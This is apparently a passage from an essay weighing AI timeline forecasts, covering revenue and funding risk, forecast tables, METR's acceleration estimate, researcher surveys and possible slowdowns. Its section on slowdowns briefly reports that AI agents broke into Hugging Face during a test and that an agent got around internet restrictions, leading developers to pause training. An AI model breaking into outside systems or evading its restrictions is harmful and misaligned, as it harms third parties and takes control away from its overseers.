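At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold. At half that pace it grows 3.2-fold, and if models stop improving it doesn't grow at all. The group warns that revenue also depends on other things, such as how much compute a developer uses to serve customers, and it expected growth to slow, which has happened. Anthropic's run rate was recently growing at an annual pace of about 2.3-fold, and OpenAI's sales stalled while its test scores were still rising. If models stopped improving, they would be even harder to sell at a good margin, because competitors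 would catch up and cut prices. Investors would also lower their forecasts for the later years that are supposed to pay for the data centers.

A fall in funding would in turn slow the research that might end a plateau. A reader of Todd contrasted AI with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple had over $250 billion in cash and no good way to invest it, so a stock market crash would hardly have slowed phone development. AI progress has come from fast growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field, and a crash would probably interrupt both.

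The link between AI progress and commercial returns isn't perfect. A developer whose models had stopped improving could cancel its next big training run and live on revenue from its existing product. Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its costs, including all its research, so it might become quite profitable for a while if it did this.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that language models can reach AGI and a 70 percent chance that funding holds. If the two are independent, the chance of each combination is the product of the two outcomes' probabilities. If they are dependent, funding might have an 85 percent chance of holding if the models can reach AGI and a 47.5 percent chance if they can't, which still gives 70 percent overall (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.475). The figures in the last column are also invented.

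| Case | Chance if independent | Chance if correlated | Chance of AGI by 2035 in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs can, funding holds | 42% | 51% | 80% |
| LLMs can, funding doesn't hold | 18% | 9% | 40% |
| LLMs can't, funding holds | 28% | 19% | 30% |
| LLMs can't, funding doesn't hold | 12% | 21% | 5% |
| **AGI by 2035, all cases** | **50%** | **51%** | |

Correlation between the risks hardly changes the overall forecast, because it makes the best and worst cases more likely by the same amount. But it greatly changes how much a funding collapse should shift one's estimates. If the risks are independent, a collapse leaves the chance that language models can reach AGI at 60 percent and lowers the chance of AGI by 2035 to 26 percent. If they are correlated, a collapse lowers those chances to 30 percent and about 16 percent, respectively.

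The crash is a reason to doubt the method if investors leave because models have stopped improving. The 26 percent is closer to right if they leave for a reason unrelated to the method, such as a new law that forbids data centers.

### Current forecasts

Forecasts made in 2026 range from next year to the middle of the century. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, gives the earliest dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the latest, which come from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments).

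| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
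| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2032 | None |
| Superforecasters, April–May | AGI by the Institute's definition | Median 2047 | It exists before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Experts, April–May | AGI by the Institute's definition | Median 2050 | It exists before 2100 (80% likely) |

The Institute's 90th-percentile standard applies to at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in each occupation, and the AI may cost no more than five times as much as the person. An AI counts only once most of the panel agrees that it exists. The cost limit probably explains little of the gap with the other forecasts, because it is much easier to meet than the requirement to beat strong professionals in every desk occupation. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, an AI that starts at 20 times the cost of a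 person would meet the limit within a year.

The experts' often-quoted median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Under the same assumption, they give a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance they give to AGI arriving this century yields roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. These figures are only approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

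Metaculus's range is also wide. In February, it gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to jdinkla, a personal web page that collects forecasts. The page also lists a May forecast that combines Metaculus with two prediction markets. Its median is 2031, and its 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to 2043.

Toby Ord's forecast of "appreciable slowing in 2027+" gives no date for AGI, but it is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures forecast for 2027. If the ECI rises by much less than 15 points that year and nobody has deliberately slowed down, Ord will look right. A rise of 25 or 30 points would be very hard to reconcile with his view.

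### How much rests on one report

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November all of them thought 2027 likely, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Taking METR's 1.9-fold speedup and crediting AI with 80 percent of the acceleration makes the pace due to AI alone roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

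times the old one. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had put the chance of this by November at under 4 percent.

The forecasters then extrapolated several trends to estimate when AI would become a superhuman researcher. The recent improvement in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and the productivity gains its staff reported gave mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7, the median was February 2027.

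Nearly all of these methods use data from the same company, so they confirm one another less than they seem to. The 1.7 is also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when it included every developer's models. METR had two possible explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. At 1.4, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, and most of the surprise would disappear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

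The group's August method shows how sensitive such dates are. It forecast an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. If AI currently makes engineers u times as fast, and the excess over 1 doubles every five months, then reaching a 20-fold speedup takes

5 × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's estimate of u = 2 gives 21 months, or spring 2028. A value of 1.04, about the lowest he thought possible, gives 44 months. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees have since told METR that the company's best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive. Taken at face value, that figure gives about four months. The answers came from informal polls and interviews about work in general, so they are a poor basis for a date, but there is little better data to put into the formula.

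In August the group was encouraged that three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue, gave similar dates for the automated coder. Three months later the group changed its forecasts substantially in response to one report.

### What three quarters of researchers doubted

Skeptics often cite a survey that AAAI published in March 2025. It accompanied a study by 24 experienced researchers who began work in summer 2024, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reports that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

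The question covered all current approaches, not only language models, and it didn't ask when AGI would arrive. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI in five years from scaling plus one new idea. Developers have since used far more RL in training, so it is debatable whether the systems of late 2026 are scaled-up versions of what respondents had in mind.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reports that 67 percent of the 475 respondents were academics and 53 percent were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31 percent answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 percent may rest on far fewer than 475 answers. The survey is decent evidence that many academics doubted simple scaling in early 2025, but it is a weak forecast for today's systems.

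Surveys have given later dates than Metaculus. In a 2023 survey that jdinkla lists, 1,714 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated AI test scores. In a 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. In spring 2026, the Institute asked experts how long METR's 80 percent time horizon would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

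Skeptics have done badly on the same kind of question, most obviously on ARC-AGI-3. Their claims about what models still lack have held up longer. No developer has shown a model that learns a job over months as a person does, and in September Marcus knew of no system that had done any of the ten tasks in his bet.

Optimists have tended to expect effects outside the laboratory too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Over a year later, the share at his own company had only just passed 80 percent. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) did better than many critics expected. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, so 16 months had brought 11 to 14 months of the predicted progress. The group was assessing its own forecast, but it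 did list errors. China hadn't merged its AI projects into one, the public was less preoccupied with AI than the scenario had assumed, and American laboratories were less secure than it had assumed.

Kokotajlo's own dates have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces his median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year and 2027 in December 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and 2027 was only the single most likely year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then pushed the forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. These figures refer to slightly different milestones, but a forecast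 that shifts by years and then back within twelve months deserves wide error bars.

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, while forecasts of AI's effects on the rest of the world have mostly been too high, with Anthropic's revenue as an exception. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires strong work in every desk occupation, so its panel's late dates may prove more accurate than its benchmark forecasts did. The AI Futures forecast concerns research inside a laboratory, so it depends less on the outside world.

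### Slowdowns that would vindicate neither side

Progress could also slow for reasons unrelated to returns or the limits of language models. Developers have already paused work over safety. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped some RL training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September it paused training and tool use for its most capable models because an agent had got around internet restrictions, and it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Amodei then called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

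Even if a two-week pause stopped all progress, it would hold scores back by only about 0.6 ECI points at the recent pace, too little to notice. A six-month pause across the industry would hold them back by over 7 points and could easily look like a plateau. Outsiders could also mistake a delay in releases for a delay in research. For example, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and much of the acceleration that METR found appears only when those models are included.

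Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecast assumes no such slowdown, so if governments took their advice and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been right.

Oxford Economics, which Ma cites, expects any legislation in Congress to develop gradually and thinks a nationwide pause on new data centers is unlikely. State and local governments will have more influence, especially in Texas, the Southeast and the Midwest, where many data centers are. Voters can still affect funding immediately, as the selloff after the midterm elections showed. That selloff had a political cause, so it should count for very little in an argument about whether language models can reach AGI.

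Electricity shortages and limited grid capacity are slowing construction too. Memory is another possible bottleneck, because every AI chip needs a lot of it. If memory makes up 30 percent of a server's cost and memory prices double, the same budget buys about 23 percent fewer servers, even if investors are as confident as before.

Market strategist Ed Yardeni thinks limits like these could prolong the boom by making companies choose their projects more carefully. Oxford Economics adds that a slower build-out would lower inflation and long-term interest rates, which would make the remaining data centers cheaper to finance.

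Chip rents can help distinguish these causes. If power, memory or local rules limit construction while customers want more computing, the chips already running become more valuable and rents rise. Rents fall if customers are losing interest. The Information's December report of falling rents and unsold servers therefore suggests weak demand more than a shortage of power, although new chips also push down the rents of old ones.
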